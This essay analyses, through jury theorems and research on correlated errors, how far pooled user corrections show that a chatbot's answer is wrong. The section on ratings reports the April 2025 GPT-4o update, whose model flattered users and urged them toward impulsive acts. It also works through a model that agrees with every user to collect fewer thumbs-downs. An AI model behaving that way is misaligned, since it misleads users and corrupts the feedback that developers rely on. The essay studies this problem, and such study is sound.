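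The 19% is less surprising than it looks, because a vegan recipe has no advantage over any other when it is judged only against a request for pasta. But results were also mixed when Liu and colleagues trained two small models on each kind of rewritten reply, using conversations from both collections. Using the complaints improved scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a test with 80 short, human-designed questions. It lowered scores in all four comparisons on WildBench, which has longer and more complex questions. Liu and colleagues concluded that users' feedback was a noisy signal to learn from.

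Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the evaluation method was at fault. They took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult prompts and had another model insert errors, for example by replacing the name of one programming library with another. This produced 2,000 faulty answers, each with simulated feedback that correctly explained how to fix the error. They then asked two models to improve the answers, with and without the feedback, and repeated the test on 1,000 real complaints.

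| | Issues resolved without feedback | Issues resolved with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, small model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Inserted errors, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% |
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% |

Telling the models only that the answer was wrong also helped. In a smaller test, the small model then fixed about 10 percentage points more of the inserted errors, and the large model about 3 points more.

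Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked at real complaints that a model had resolved only when it saw the feedback. A language model judging the replies should always have preferred the one that resolved the complaint, but it did so in only 54% of cases for the small model and 34% for the large one. It often seemed to favor better style instead. This is good evidence that Liu and colleagues' comparisons could have undervalued feedback, but it doesn't account for their training results, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues did no training.

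Neither paper measured how often users are right. Liu and colleagues measured which replies a scoring program preferred and how models performed after training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured whether a new reply dealt with the complaint. Their simulated feedback was correct by design, so it shows how useful true corrections are but not how common they are. With real complaints, a model could get credit for giving in to a mistaken user. The measure was also less reliable for real complaints, where agreement between the judge and human annotators was only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for inserted errors, on the same kind of scale as before.

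The reward model that Peng and colleagues built gives indirect evidence that pooled user feedback contains information about the truth. Its larger version scored 65.6 on a test of choosing objectively correct answers, slightly above the 64.4 of the best conventional reward model they compared it with. But they built it from a language model that already contained a great deal of knowledge, so user feedback can't account for all of its accuracy. With the amount of data held constant, feedback from ten times as many users gave better results, as one would expect if different users make different mistakes.

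### When ratings reward agreement

A thumbs-up is even harder to interpret than a written correction, because users may press it when they like that the model agrees with them. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o appears to be an example. By OpenAI's account, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's automated tests looked good and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". It completed the release on Friday, April 25, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the harm, and began a full rollback to the previous version on Monday.

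The thumbs ratings were one of several possible causes, since the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part" once they were combined. The company believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback can sometimes favor more agreeable responses and had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

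The figures on real users' pushback fit that suspicion. Pushback depended more on whether the chatbot agreed with users than on whether it was correct. Users were 2.7 times as likely to push back on a correct response if it challenged their position than if it endorsed it, and about twice as likely when the response was wrong.

Such ratings can be informative and still reward replies for agreeing with the user. Suppose that users already favor A or B, and that they give a thumbs-down to 30% of replies that contradict them and 10% of replies that agree with them, whether or not the reply is correct. If 70% of users favor the correct answer, a wrong reply gets a thumbs-down from 24% of them (0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 10%) and a right reply from 16%. A thumbs-down is therefore 1.5 times as likely for a wrong reply as for a right one, so it is evidence of an error, as OpenAI assumed.

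A model that can tell from each message which answer the user favors can lower its thumbs-down rate from 16% to 10% by agreeing with every user instead of giving everyone the right answer. It is then right only 70% of the time. On a question where 70% of users favor the wrong answer, the right reply gets more thumbs-downs than the wrong one, so even a developer who only counts the ratings will draw the wrong conclusion.

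## Why do many users make the same mistake?

Users of a chatbot rarely see one another's conversations, so one user's correction usually has no effect on another's. That makes the corrections causally independent, but not independent in the sense the jury theorem requires. A secret ballot, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, stops one person's vote from influencing another's, but two voters who have heard the same lying witness can still make the same mistake.

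### How strangers' errors become linked

*Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) explains such correlations with a principle from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. If two things are correlated and neither influences the other, the correlation comes from their *common causes* (anything that influences both). Someone who knows all the common causes can't predict one of the two things any better by learning about the other.

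The truth is one common cause of the jurors' verdicts, but there are usually others. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine that sunny weather makes jurors more lenient. Someone who already knows that the defendant is innocent and hears the first juror say so should think it more likely that the day is sunny, and therefore that the second juror will also say "innocent". A bad night's sleep affects only one juror, so it may make that juror less reliable but doesn't link the juror's errors to anyone else's.

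A misleading video can link chatbot users' errors in the same way. Suppose that 80% of users are right on most questions, but only 30% are right on the one question in ten where a popular video has misled people. Overall, a user is wrong 25% of the time. If a developer learns that one user is wrong about a question, the probability that a video has misled people about it rises from 10% to 28%. The probability that the next user is also wrong then rises from 25% to 34%, although the two have never communicated.

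If the developer knew which questions had a misleading video, they could separate those questions from the rest. Users' errors would then no longer be linked within either group, but most users would be wrong on the questions with a video. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a tension between independence and competence. As an analysis accounts for more shared causes, independence becomes more plausible, but it also becomes more likely that most people are wrong in some of the cases it separates out.

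Besides shared sources of information, common causes can include a shared language, a shared method, or working in the same heat. People can also share a preference, such as one for answers that agree with them, which may have skewed the ratings of GPT-4o.

### One origin behind many reports

A *shared source* is a person, post, publication or AI system that several users get their verdict from. For example, thousands of people may repeat a viral post's claim to a chatbot without mentioning where they saw it.

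Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *Science by social media*, showed people blog posts about climate change and varied whether the post and the comments supported the scientific consensus. Readers' beliefs depended partly on how widely other readers seemed to share the post's opinion. A post with approving comments may therefore persuade more people than the same post without them.

People can also see a claim on many websites without realizing that it has one origin. *Internet Blogs, Polar Bears, and Climate-Change Denial by Proxy* (Harvey, van den Berg and Ellers, 2018) examined what blogs and scientific articles concluded about Arctic sea ice and polar bears. According to a co-author's summary on the website Skeptical Science, about half of the 90 blogs agreed with most of the scientific literature and the rest took the opposite position. *Limits of repetition in the illusion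 of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues) reports that 80% of the 45 science-denying blogs cited a single blog, Polar Bear Science.

These 36 blogs relied on the same source, so a reader who found the same claim on five of them could easily think that five people had looked into it. The researchers could count how many blogs relied on that source because the blogs cited it. When users simply tell a chatbot "that's wrong", they cite nothing that would allow a similar count.

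Deliberate coordination can produce a similar pattern. *Scientists targeted by dark PR tactics* compared nine articles attacking two scientists and found that the articles about one scientist, though published in different outlets, were similar enough to suggest a single source.

### Mistakes in reference works

Some users look up the answer before they object. This usually makes them more reliable, but if they all consult the same reference work and it is wrong, they will all make the same mistake. In 2008 an American student added an invented nickname, "Brazilian aardvark", to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, and newspapers later repeated it. Anyone who then checked the name would have found several publications that seemed to confirm it. A mistake in a widely used textbook could also mislead everyone who learned from it.

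Searching more widely doesn't always help, and it didn't in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. Their paper cites five earlier experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true.

A correct reference can also become outdated. One question in the experiment asked which country has the most forest per person. The correct answer was Suriname when participants took part, but the researchers note that by November 29 it was Guyana. If a model with up-to-date information answers "Guyana", everyone who checks an older list will have the same good reason to object, but will be wrong.

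### Mistakes that people make separately

People can share a misconception without copying it from anyone. Many people think Sydney is the capital of Australia. This is a sensible guess, because Sydney is the country's largest and best-known city, as many capitals are in their own countries. If a model correctly answers "Canberra", some users will object because they have made the same inference.

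The experiment's question about the deadliest single man-eating animal has a similar trap. People who know that mosquitoes kill more humans than any other animal could easily overlook the word "single" and reject the correct answer, a tigress. In this case, users who know something about the subject are more likely to make the mistake than those who know nothing.

Memories can go wrong in the same way. Many people remember Darth Vader saying "Luke, I am your father", but in the film he says "No, I am your father". Some probably picked up the misquotation from parodies. Others may have altered the line themselves, because out of context it makes more sense with Luke's name in it. Both groups would submit the same correction, so a developer could not tell from the wording which users had copied the mistake.

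### Answers that many people misread

The model's own wording can mislead many users in the same way. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that when language models disagreed with false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, they tended to do so indirectly and to mix in some agreement. A study with 300 people suggested that this ambiguity may leave misconceptions uncorrected. Users who take such replies as partial agreement may all keep insisting on the same mistake.

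Ambiguity doesn't always cause people to make the same mistake. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people about designs for a chatbot that displays its confidence, for example as 85%. Some took the percentage as the probability that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked. When interpretations vary this much, the resulting errors may vary too, and varied errors distort a pooled judgment less than a single misreading that nearly everyone shares.

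Researchers can measure how closely people's errors coincide when they read the same text. ChaosNLI is a collection of short texts with 100 people's judgments of each, for instance on whether one sentence contradicts another. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimated that ten of these judgments are as informative as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on which of three sets of texts people had read. The number is below ten because some texts mislead many readers and others hardly any.

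The true loss is probably greater. Kohli counted a judgment as wrong if it differed from the majority's, so a mistake that most readers made would count as correct.

### Checking one chatbot with another

Another AI system can also be a shared source. If many users ask the same second chatbot whether the first one is right, their corrections may all repeat the second chatbot's answer.

The evidence on how often people do this is only rough. Clear Spark Digital's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (2026) reports a survey of 2,127 US adults in April 2026. Of those who used AI, 15% said they checked answers with a different AI tool and 41% said they asked the same tool follow-up questions. Google was by far the most popular way to check. The company is a marketing firm and recruited its participants from an online panel, so the percentages are approximate at best.

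*Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) studied Reddit posts about legal advice from AI. In 15 posts, or 9.8%, people described comparing several models, and one of them made the models "argue with each other". In about twice as many posts, someone got an answer from an AI system and then asked Reddit users to check it. People who post about AI on Reddit are unlikely to be typical users, but 9.8% is not far from the survey's 15%.

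A second chatbot would be a very good check on the first if their mistakes were unrelated. Kohli tested this with nine models from seven developers on the same texts that people had judged. On 1,000 items from one set, the nine models' verdicts were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent models with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but nine independent models that agreed would have been right almost every time.

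Using chatbots from different companies did little to prevent shared errors. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors, with a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models. When Kohli told the models to reason step by step, the average correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46.

When Kohli looked only at the 179 items on which at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only about 2.7 independent ones. This suggests that the models were making real mistakes in common, and that ambiguous texts don't fully explain the overlap.

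Legal questions are closer to what users might ask a chatbot. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, each with one correct option and three wrong ones. The models had no internet access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models choosing at random among the wrong options would agree only a third of the time. (The 87% will be somewhat too high if it includes questions that only one model got wrong, since there is then nothing for that model to disagree with.)

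These shared errors also made voting less useful. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the choice with the most votes was right on only 84.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%.

Manrique and colleagues looked at the ten questions that the fewest models got right. Two were about a document that the models didn't have, and one depended on a court ruling issued after their training. Two had answers such as "both" or "none", but the models chose something more specific. One had a misprinted option, "thirty percent (10%)". Human users could make the same mistake for similar reasons, such as missing evidence, outdated information or a badly written question.

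Something similar happens with numerical questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough estimates of quantities. The models tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. Errors had a correlation of 0.59 between different models and 0.91 between two answers from the same model. With a correlation of 0.91, 30 answers from one model carry about as much information as 1.1 independent answers. Asking the same chatbot again is therefore a poor way to check an answer, although a follow-up question that points out a specific problem may work better than repeating the original one.

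In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate. This seems to support seeking a second opinion, but the researchers had written the chatbot's wrong answers themselves. Other chatbots were probably less likely to repeat these answers than to repeat a mistake the first model had made on its own. The participants who consulted other AI tools may also have been better at finding answers in general.

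Errors shared between models can mislead users who check an AI system's answer with other chatbots. If the system is right and other popular chatbots make the same error, many users may submit the same mistaken correction. If the system makes that error too, users who check will see the answers agree and won't object, so the developer will receive few corrections of a wrong answer.

### When the shared source is right

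A shared source can also lead many users to the same correct claim. The users who correctly told Grokipedia about SpaceX's initial public offering had probably all relied on the same announcement, directly or through news reports. A hundred such suggestions would be little better evidence than one.

One good source can be stronger evidence than many independent opinions. If an official source is right 99% of the time, whichever answer is true, its statement has a likelihood ratio of 99. Eleven independent users who are each right 60% of the time and all agree have a combined ratio of about 86. So if a developer discovers that a hundred corrections come from one announcement, their number should count for much less, but the announcement may still be enough to show that the model is wrong.

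Whether people who share a source are right depends on how good the source is, and the number of people who repeat it is a poor guide to that. The polar bear blogs shared a source and were wrong, but the blogs on the other side presumably shared sources too, since they agreed with the same scientific literature.

### Has anyone measured the correlation in real corrections?

A search of research papers posted since mid-2025 found no direct measurement of how strongly users' corrections of a deployed model are correlated, though an older or unpublished study may exist. Kohli's figures for human readers come closest, but those readers were judging short texts for researchers and had no chatbot answer to accept or reject.

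Simulated feedback can't show whether users make the same mistakes. In the experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, the model that inserted each error also wrote the user's objection to it, so there were no mistaken objections to compare.

Public chat logs are not ideal either, because few of the users in them are likely to have received exactly the same answer. A developer whose model gives many people the same answer has better data. Suppose experts have confirmed a large set of answers as correct, 1,000 users see each one, and 0.5% of users object on average. If the objections were independent, most answers would get between one and nine, and hardly any would get more than 15. If a correct answer got 50, the objections would almost certainly have a common cause, but the developer couldn't tell from the number alone whether it was a video, an old textbook or a confusing sentence in the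 answer.

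## How much evidence is left when users' errors are correlated?

A common cause that influences only a few users hardly weakens the evidence from a large pool of corrections, but one that influences many can make a million verdicts no stronger as evidence than one. Jury theorists have several models for calculating how much evidence remains, and all of them assume that every user gives a verdict.

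### Copying from one source

Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*, wanted results that would hold both for juries and for machines that work as long as most of their parts do. The classic model that goes back to their paper adds a shared source, which jury theorists call an opinion leader. The source has a view but doesn't vote. Each user adopts the source's verdict with probability π, the *copying rate*, and otherwise makes an independent judgment with competence *p*. So a user is right with probability

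- π + (1 − π)p if the source is right
- (1 − π)p if the source is wrong, because only users who didn't copy it can then be right.

Suppose users have a competence of 0.6, the source is also right 60% of the time, and the copying rate is 0.3. Each user is right with probability 0.72 when the source is right and 0.42 when it is wrong. Among a million users, the share who are right will be very close to 72% or 42%. The majority is therefore right exactly when the source is right, which is 60% of the time, the same as a single user.

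Smaller groups do slightly better:

| Users | Majority right if nobody copies | Majority right if 30% copy one source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% |
| 11 | 75% | 68% |
| 101 | 98% | 62% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 60% |

When the source is wrong, 11 users still have a 29% chance of reaching a correct majority, because enough of them may happen to judge for themselves and get the answer right. With 101 users, that chance is only 5%. Luck matters less in a larger crowd, so the majority is more likely to match the source, whether the source is right or wrong.

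A large majority can overrule a wrong source only if more than half the users are right despite it, so (1 − π)p must be above one half. Rearranged, this gives the threshold that Dietrich and Spiekermann report in their handbook chapter:

π < 1 − 1 ÷ (2p)

| Users' competence | Copying rate must be below |
|---|---|
| 0.51 | 2% |
| 0.55 | 9% |
| 0.60 | 17% |
| 0.75 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 44% |

Even perfectly competent users can't overrule a source that more than half of them copy. If more than half of users are still right when the source is wrong, the majority of a large enough crowd is almost certain to be right, as in Condorcet's original theorem, but the crowd may have to be very large. At a competence of 0.6 and a copying rate of 15%, only 51% of users are right when the source is wrong. The majority of 1,001 users is then right about 89% of the time overall, and it takes about 10,000 users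 to reach 99%. Few developers could estimate the copying rate precisely enough to tell 15% from 20%, but that difference lowers the chance that the majority of a huge crowd is right from almost 100% to 60%.

Questions with more than two answers have a similar threshold. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) uses a theorem in which the copying rate must stay below *d* ÷ (1 + *d*) for the correct answer to win in a large crowd. Here *d* is the gap between how often users choose the correct answer on their own and how often they choose its closest rival. With two answers, this is the same threshold as before. In the earlier example with five answers, 35% of users chose the correct one and 20% chose a tempting wrong one. The gap is 0.15, so the tempting answer will win in a large crowd if more than about 13% of users copy a source that promotes it.

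### Copying from several sources

The same amount of copying does much less harm if users divide it among unrelated sources. Suppose the 30% who copy are split equally among five sources, each independently right 60% of the time. The share of users who are right is then 42% plus 6 percentage points for each source that is right, so two right sources bring it to 54%, a majority. At least two of the five are right about 91% of the time, so the majority of a million users is right that often, compared with 60% when everyone who copies uses the same source.

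More sources don't always help, though. With three sources, each one that is right adds 10 percentage points to the share of users who are right, so one right source is enough for a correct majority, and the majority is right 94% of the time. With four, each adds only 7.5 points, so one right source leaves the share just short of half, and the majority is right 82% of the time. With ten sources, it is right 99% of the time.

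These figures assume that the sources are unrelated. The 36 blogs that cited Polar Bear Science, for example, would count as roughly one source.

### How many independent users is a crowd worth?

The copying model describes one kind of dependence. A more general approach uses the correlation ρ between users to calculate an *effective number*. This is the number of independent users who would match the correlated ones in one respect, which is how much the share of right verdicts varies from question to question.

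Score each verdict 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The variance of one score, which is its standard deviation squared, is p(1 − p). Call this *v*. The variance of the total score of *n* users has two parts:

- Each user contributes *v*, which makes *nv*.
- Each user is also paired with *n* − 1 others, and every such pairing contributes ρ*v*, which makes *n*(*n* − 1)ρ*v*.

The share who are right is the total divided by *n*, so its variance is the variance of the total divided by *n*²:

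variance of the share = v × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

With *m* independent users, the variance would be *v* ÷ *m*. The two variances are equal when

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the effective number. As *n* grows, it approaches 1 ÷ ρ and never exceeds it.

| Correlation | 10 users | 100 users | 1,000 users | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.09 | 5.5 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 11.1 |
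| 0.30 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice between any two people. It reduces the evidence from ten users by less than one user's worth, but it limits a million users to no more evidence than 100 independent users would provide. The formula also reproduces the result for Kohli's nine language models, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Nine divided by (1 + 8 × 0.39) is about 2.2.

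Karge links this approach to the copying model. If the source and the users are equally accurate, then

ρ = π²

Two users' errors are linked only if both copy the source, which happens with probability π². If either judges independently, knowing whether one is right doesn't help to predict whether the other is. A copying rate of 10% therefore produces a correlation of only 0.01, and a rate of 50% produces 0.25, which limits the effective number to 4.

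In the example with one source, the copying rate of 0.3 gives a correlation of 0.09, so a million users have an effective number of about 11. But the majority among 11 independent users with a competence of 0.6 would be right 75% of the time, while the majority among the million users is right only 60% of the time.

The effective number gets the variance right but not the shape of the distribution. The share of users who are right averages 60%, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, both for 11 independent users and for a million users with one source. The most likely shares for the 11 users are near the average, but for the million users the share is 72% in three cases out of five and 42% in the other two, so the majority is wrong in those two.

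The effective number can also understate how accurate the majority is. With a copying rate of 15%, it can't exceed about 44, and the majority of 44 independent users would be right roughly 91% of the time. But 15% is below the threshold, so the majority of a million users is almost always right.

### What the correlation leaves out

Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, considered three jurors who are each right 75% of the time, with a correlation of 0.2 between every pair. These numbers don't determine how often the majority is right, so he calculated the lowest and highest values they allow.

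| Jurors who are right | Independent | Correlated, worst case | Correlated, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 42% | 55% | 45% |
| Exactly two | 42% | 15% | 45% |
| Exactly one | 14% | 30% | 0% |
| None | 2% | 0% | 10% |
| Majority right | 84% | 70% | 90% |

In the worst case, jurors make mistakes in pairs. Two mistakes are enough to produce a wrong verdict, and the majority does worse than a single juror. In the best case, all three jurors are wrong whenever the majority is wrong. The third mistake does no further damage, so the same number of individual errors produces fewer wrong verdicts, and the majority does better than if the jurors had been independent.

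When users sometimes copy one source, the result falls between these extremes. If the source is also right 75% of the time and each user copies it about 45% of the time, the correlation is again 0.2, and the majority of three is right about 80% of the time.

The effect of positive correlation depends heavily on the rest of the distribution of votes. Kaniovski proved that such correlation always makes a competent jury less reliable under one set of assumptions about the distribution, but has no effect on a simple majority under another.

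The accuracy of the source matters too. When it differs from the users' own competence, Karge's formula becomes

ρ = π² × s(1 − s) ÷ (a(1 − a))

Here *s* is the source's accuracy, and *a* = π*s* + (1 − π)*p* is how often users are right once copying is taken into account. With a competence of 0.6 and a copying rate of 0.3, the formula gives these results:

| Source's accuracy | Correlation | Largest possible effective number | Majority of a million right |
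|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.092 | 11 | 50% |
| 0.60 | 0.090 | 11 | 60% |
| 0.90 | 0.038 | 26 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 0.004 | 228 | 99% |

The first two rows have almost the same correlation, but in the first row the majority is no better than a coin toss. In the last row, copying raises an individual user's accuracy from 60% to about 72%, and that of a three-user majority from 65% to about 80%. It makes only very large crowds less accurate, because a million users who all judged for themselves would be right even more often than the source.

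### When everyone relies on the same evidence

In the copying model, some users always reach the answer on their own, but often nobody can, because everyone has to work from the same documents. Dietrich and List (2004) argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that this is normal in court and on many expert panels. Jurors didn't see the crime, so their votes depend on what happened only through the evidence.

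Suppose that users can settle a question only by reading one technical article. The article is right 90% of the time, and each user understands it correctly 70% of the time. A user who misreads it gets the opposite answer. Each user is therefore right 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). If their errors were independent, Condorcet's theorem would imply that the majority of a large group is almost certainly right. But the majority of a million users will almost certainly agree with the article, so it will be right only 90% of the time.

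Dietrich and List proved the general result that as a jury grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. They also showed that even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, depending on how much certainty a court demands.

The same can happen to a developer. If the article is equally reliable whichever answer is true, the verdict of a huge crowd has a likelihood ratio of at most 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. With prior odds of 1 to 19, this raises the probability that the model is wrong from 5% to about 32%. To be 99% sure, the developer would need a ratio of 1,881, which means the article would have to be wrong less than once in about 1,900 cases. Adding readers of the same article can't raise the ratio above 9, but a second, unrelated article that was also right 90% of the time would raise the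 combined ratio to 81 and the probability to 81%.

### Why independence and competence conflict

Both models keep Condorcet's mathematics but change his independence assumption. In both, users' errors are independent once we know what the source or the article says.

As the example of the misleading video showed, however, accounting for every common cause also separates out questions on which most users are wrong. Whatever we take as given, one of Condorcet's two premises is implausible:

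| What we take as given | Are users independent? | Are they right more than half the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Plausibly |
| The correct answer | No | Plausibly |
| The correct answer and every common cause | Plausibly | Not on every question |

Dietrich and Spiekermann's handbook chapter gives the example of an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on a security recording. Most jurors will be wrong, and those who reach the right verdict may do so because they weren't paying attention. Given the recording, the jurors' errors may well be independent, because they depend on things like who was tired or distracted. But each juror's chance of being right is far below one half, so adding jurors makes a wrongful conviction more likely.

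A developer considering one disputed answer doesn't know whether users' competence is above one half, even if users are independent once the common causes are held fixed, as Dietrich and Spiekermann would accept. As in Goodin and Estlund's test, an 80% vote for B fits a competence of either 0.8 or 0.2, and asking another million users won't show which it is.

### Larger crowds can be better without being infallible

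Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010), in *Epistemic democracy with defensible premises*, resolve the conflict by requiring less competence. Users' competence may fall below one half on some questions, as long as it is above one half by the same amount at least as often. For example, a competence of 0.7 must be at least as common as a competence of 0.3. Users must also be independent given all common causes, and all equally competent on any one question.

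Under these premises, larger groups are still more reliable, but they don't become infallible. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that users' competence is above one half, plus half the probability that it is exactly one half.

Suppose each user has an 80% chance of being right on 85% of questions, a 50% chance on 5% and a 20% chance on the remaining 10%. One user is then right 72.5% of the time. A majority of 11 users is right about 87% of the time, and adding more users barely helps, because the majority's accuracy only approaches 87.5% as the group grows. If 80% of a huge crowd choose B, the likelihood ratio is 0.85 ÷ 0.10 = 8.5, assuming that misleading circumstances are equally common whichever answer is true. That raises the probability that the model is wrong from 5% to about 31%.

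If good circumstances don't match bad ones at every distance from one half, the majority can become less reliable as the group grows. This happened in the copying example when the group grew from 11 users to a million. Users' competence was 0.72 in 60% of cases and 0.42 in the other 40%, so they were usually competent. But 0.42 was common, and 0.58, which is equally far above one half, never occurred. Adding voters helps little when competence is well above one half, because the majority is already likely to be right, and does more harm when competence is just below one half.

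This theorem also allows users to discuss a question before voting, which seems to threaten independence under Condorcet's premises. Whatever they tell one another becomes part of the shared circumstances, so it doesn't break the theorem's premise. Discussion helps if it makes users competent on more questions. If users work through a proof together on a forum, their votes may become correlated, but their verdict could still be more reliable than before. If they only pass on a rumor, their votes become just as correlated, but the users are no more competent.

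### When large crowds stay reliable

Other theorists have been more optimistic about dependent voters. According to Kaniovski's summary, Krishna Ladha found in a 1992 paper that both of Condorcet's conclusions can hold if the average correlation between voters stays below a limit, which is lower for larger groups.

The effective number depends on the average correlation across all pairs of users, so how many people a source reaches can matter more than how heavily each person depends on it. A million users might be split into 10,000 chat groups of 100, where everyone in a group copies the same source and the groups' sources are unrelated. Users within a group are perfectly correlated, but almost every pair of users belongs to different groups, so the average correlation is only about 0.0001 and the effective number is 10,000. If each source is right 60% of the time, the majority is almost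 certain to be right. Although these users always copy, they are far more reliable together than a million users who each copy a single shared source only 30% of the time.

A low average correlation also guarantees a minimum reliability, whatever the dependence looks like. Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how often a quantity can fall a given distance below its average. Applied to a very large crowd with average competence *p* above one half, it gives

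P(majority right) ≥ (p − ½)² ÷ ((p − ½)² + ρp(1 − p))

For users with a competence of 0.6, the minimum probability that the majority is right is 32% at a correlation of 0.09, about 81% at 0.01 and 98% at 0.001. So a developer who knew that the correlation was 0.001 could rely on the majority without knowing what caused the correlation. At 0.09 the guarantee is useless, and the developer would have to find out how the users are connected.

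Ladha later studied voters who share information. Their votes are conditionally independent but correlated overall, as in the models above. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe their theorem as a more general version of one Ladha published in 1993, so not all of his results support the idea that huge crowds are infallible.

Berg (1993) modeled people voting one after another, with each person's competence depending on all the earlier votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this work as showing that larger groups can become more reliable despite some dependence. But Kaniovski notes that such a process can also get stuck on the wrong alternative. Sequential voting is more like a public forum, where people see earlier complaints before adding their own, than like private conversations with a chatbot.

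Marcus Pivato goes furthest. According to Dietrich and Spiekermann's handbook chapter, he shows that a crowd can still be infallible in the limit under surprisingly strong dependence, if it uses a suitable voting rule. The copying example illustrates how a different rule could help. With a competence of 0.6, a copying rate of 0.3 and a million users, only four results are possible:

| Correct answer | Source says | Users who choose B |
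|---|---|---|
| B | B | 72% |
| B | A | 42% |
| A | B | 58% |
| A | A | 28% |

All four percentages are different, so a developer who knew the competence and the copying rate could work out the correct answer every time. If 58% of users chose B, the correct answer would be A, because B would have received 72% if it were true and the source supported it. Taking a simple majority discards much of the information in the votes.

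It is hard to know how competent users are and how correlated their errors are. Independent users with a competence of 0.58 would also give B 58% of the vote when B is true, so a developer who wrongly assumed that they were copying would reject a correct majority. Likewise, a limit on the average correlation is useful only to someone who can show that it holds. The optimistic theorems identify conditions in which the conflict between independence and competence does little harm, such as many small and unrelated sources, but a developer still has to find out whether users' corrections meet those conditions.

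### When agreement is too good to be true

A common cause can also make unanimity weaker evidence. In Kaniovski's example, three independent jurors are all right 42.2% of the time and all wrong 1.6% of the time, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 27. With a correlation of 0.2, these figures are 50.6% and 4.4% in one of his solutions. The jurors agree more often, but the ratio falls to about 12.

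With enough people, further agreement can make the evidence weaker. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analyze this in *Too good to be true*, using an imaginary Roman pot made in either Britain or Italy. A test for British clay is positive for 70% of British pots and 30% of Italian ones. But 1% of pots were contaminated at the factory with the substance the test detects, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. If the two origins are equally likely at first, five positive results in a row make a British origin about 95% likely. Every further positive result then lowers the probability, which keeps falling toward 50%. This happens because a long run of positive results is much more likely from a contaminated pot than from an ordinary British one, and a contaminated pot's results give no evidence of where it was made.

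The same reasoning applies to users. Suppose that they have a competence of 0.8, but there is a 1% chance that a common cause makes everyone choose B, whichever answer is true. If *n* users all choose B, the likelihood ratio is

(0.99 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.01) ÷ (0.99 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.01)

| Users who all choose B | Likelihood ratio if independent | Likelihood ratio with a 1% chance of a common cause | Probability that the model is wrong (5% before) |
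|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.9 | 17% |
| 2 | 16 | 13 | 41% |
| 4 | 256 | 36 | 65% |
| 10 | about 1 million | 12 | 38% |
| 20 | about 1 trillion | 2.1 | 10% |
| 30 | about 10¹⁸ | 1.1 | 6% |

The last column uses the ratios that allow for a common cause. Four unanimous users are the strongest evidence in this example. Thirty are almost no evidence, because 30 independent users with a competence of 0.8 would all be right only about once in 800 cases. Although the common cause was unlikely to begin with, it is about eight times as likely to have produced this result. The doubt about shared misconceptions considered earlier can put a ceiling on the likelihood ratio, but here the ratio eventually falls as more users agree, because unanimity is itself a sign of the common cause.

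A common cause that persuades literally everyone is an extreme assumption. Suppose instead that it makes each user choose B with probability 90%, as in the example of the pot. Ten users then give these likelihood ratios:

| Votes for B and A | Likelihood ratio for B |
|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 31 |
| 9 to 1 | 70 |
| 8 to 2 | 150 |
| 7 to 3 | 148 |
| 6 to 4 | 16 |

The most convincing result is 8 to 2, the expected split among ten users who are each right 80% of the time. The two dissenting votes make it more credible that the other eight users judged for themselves. Under the margin rule, the unanimous vote would be the strongest evidence instead.

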